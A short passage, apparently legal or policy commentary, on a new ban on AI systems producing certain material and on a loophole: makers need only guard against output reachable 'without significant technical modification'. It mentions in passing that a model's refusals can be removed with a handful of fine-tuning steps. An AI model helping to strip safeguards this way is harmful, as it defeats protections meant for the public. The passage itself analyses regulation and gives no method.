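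The new ban also applies to deployers, the organisations and professionals who use AI systems, if they use one to make such material, even by getting round its safeguards. But the maker of a system that isn't intended for such material has to guard only against output that a user can get "without requiring significant technical modification", and the text doesn't define "significant". Removing a model's refusals can take a handful of fine-tuning steps, and fitting a release hook to a camera drone might take an afternoon. If courts considered such quick changes significant, a rule like this wouldn't require the maker to prevent them.
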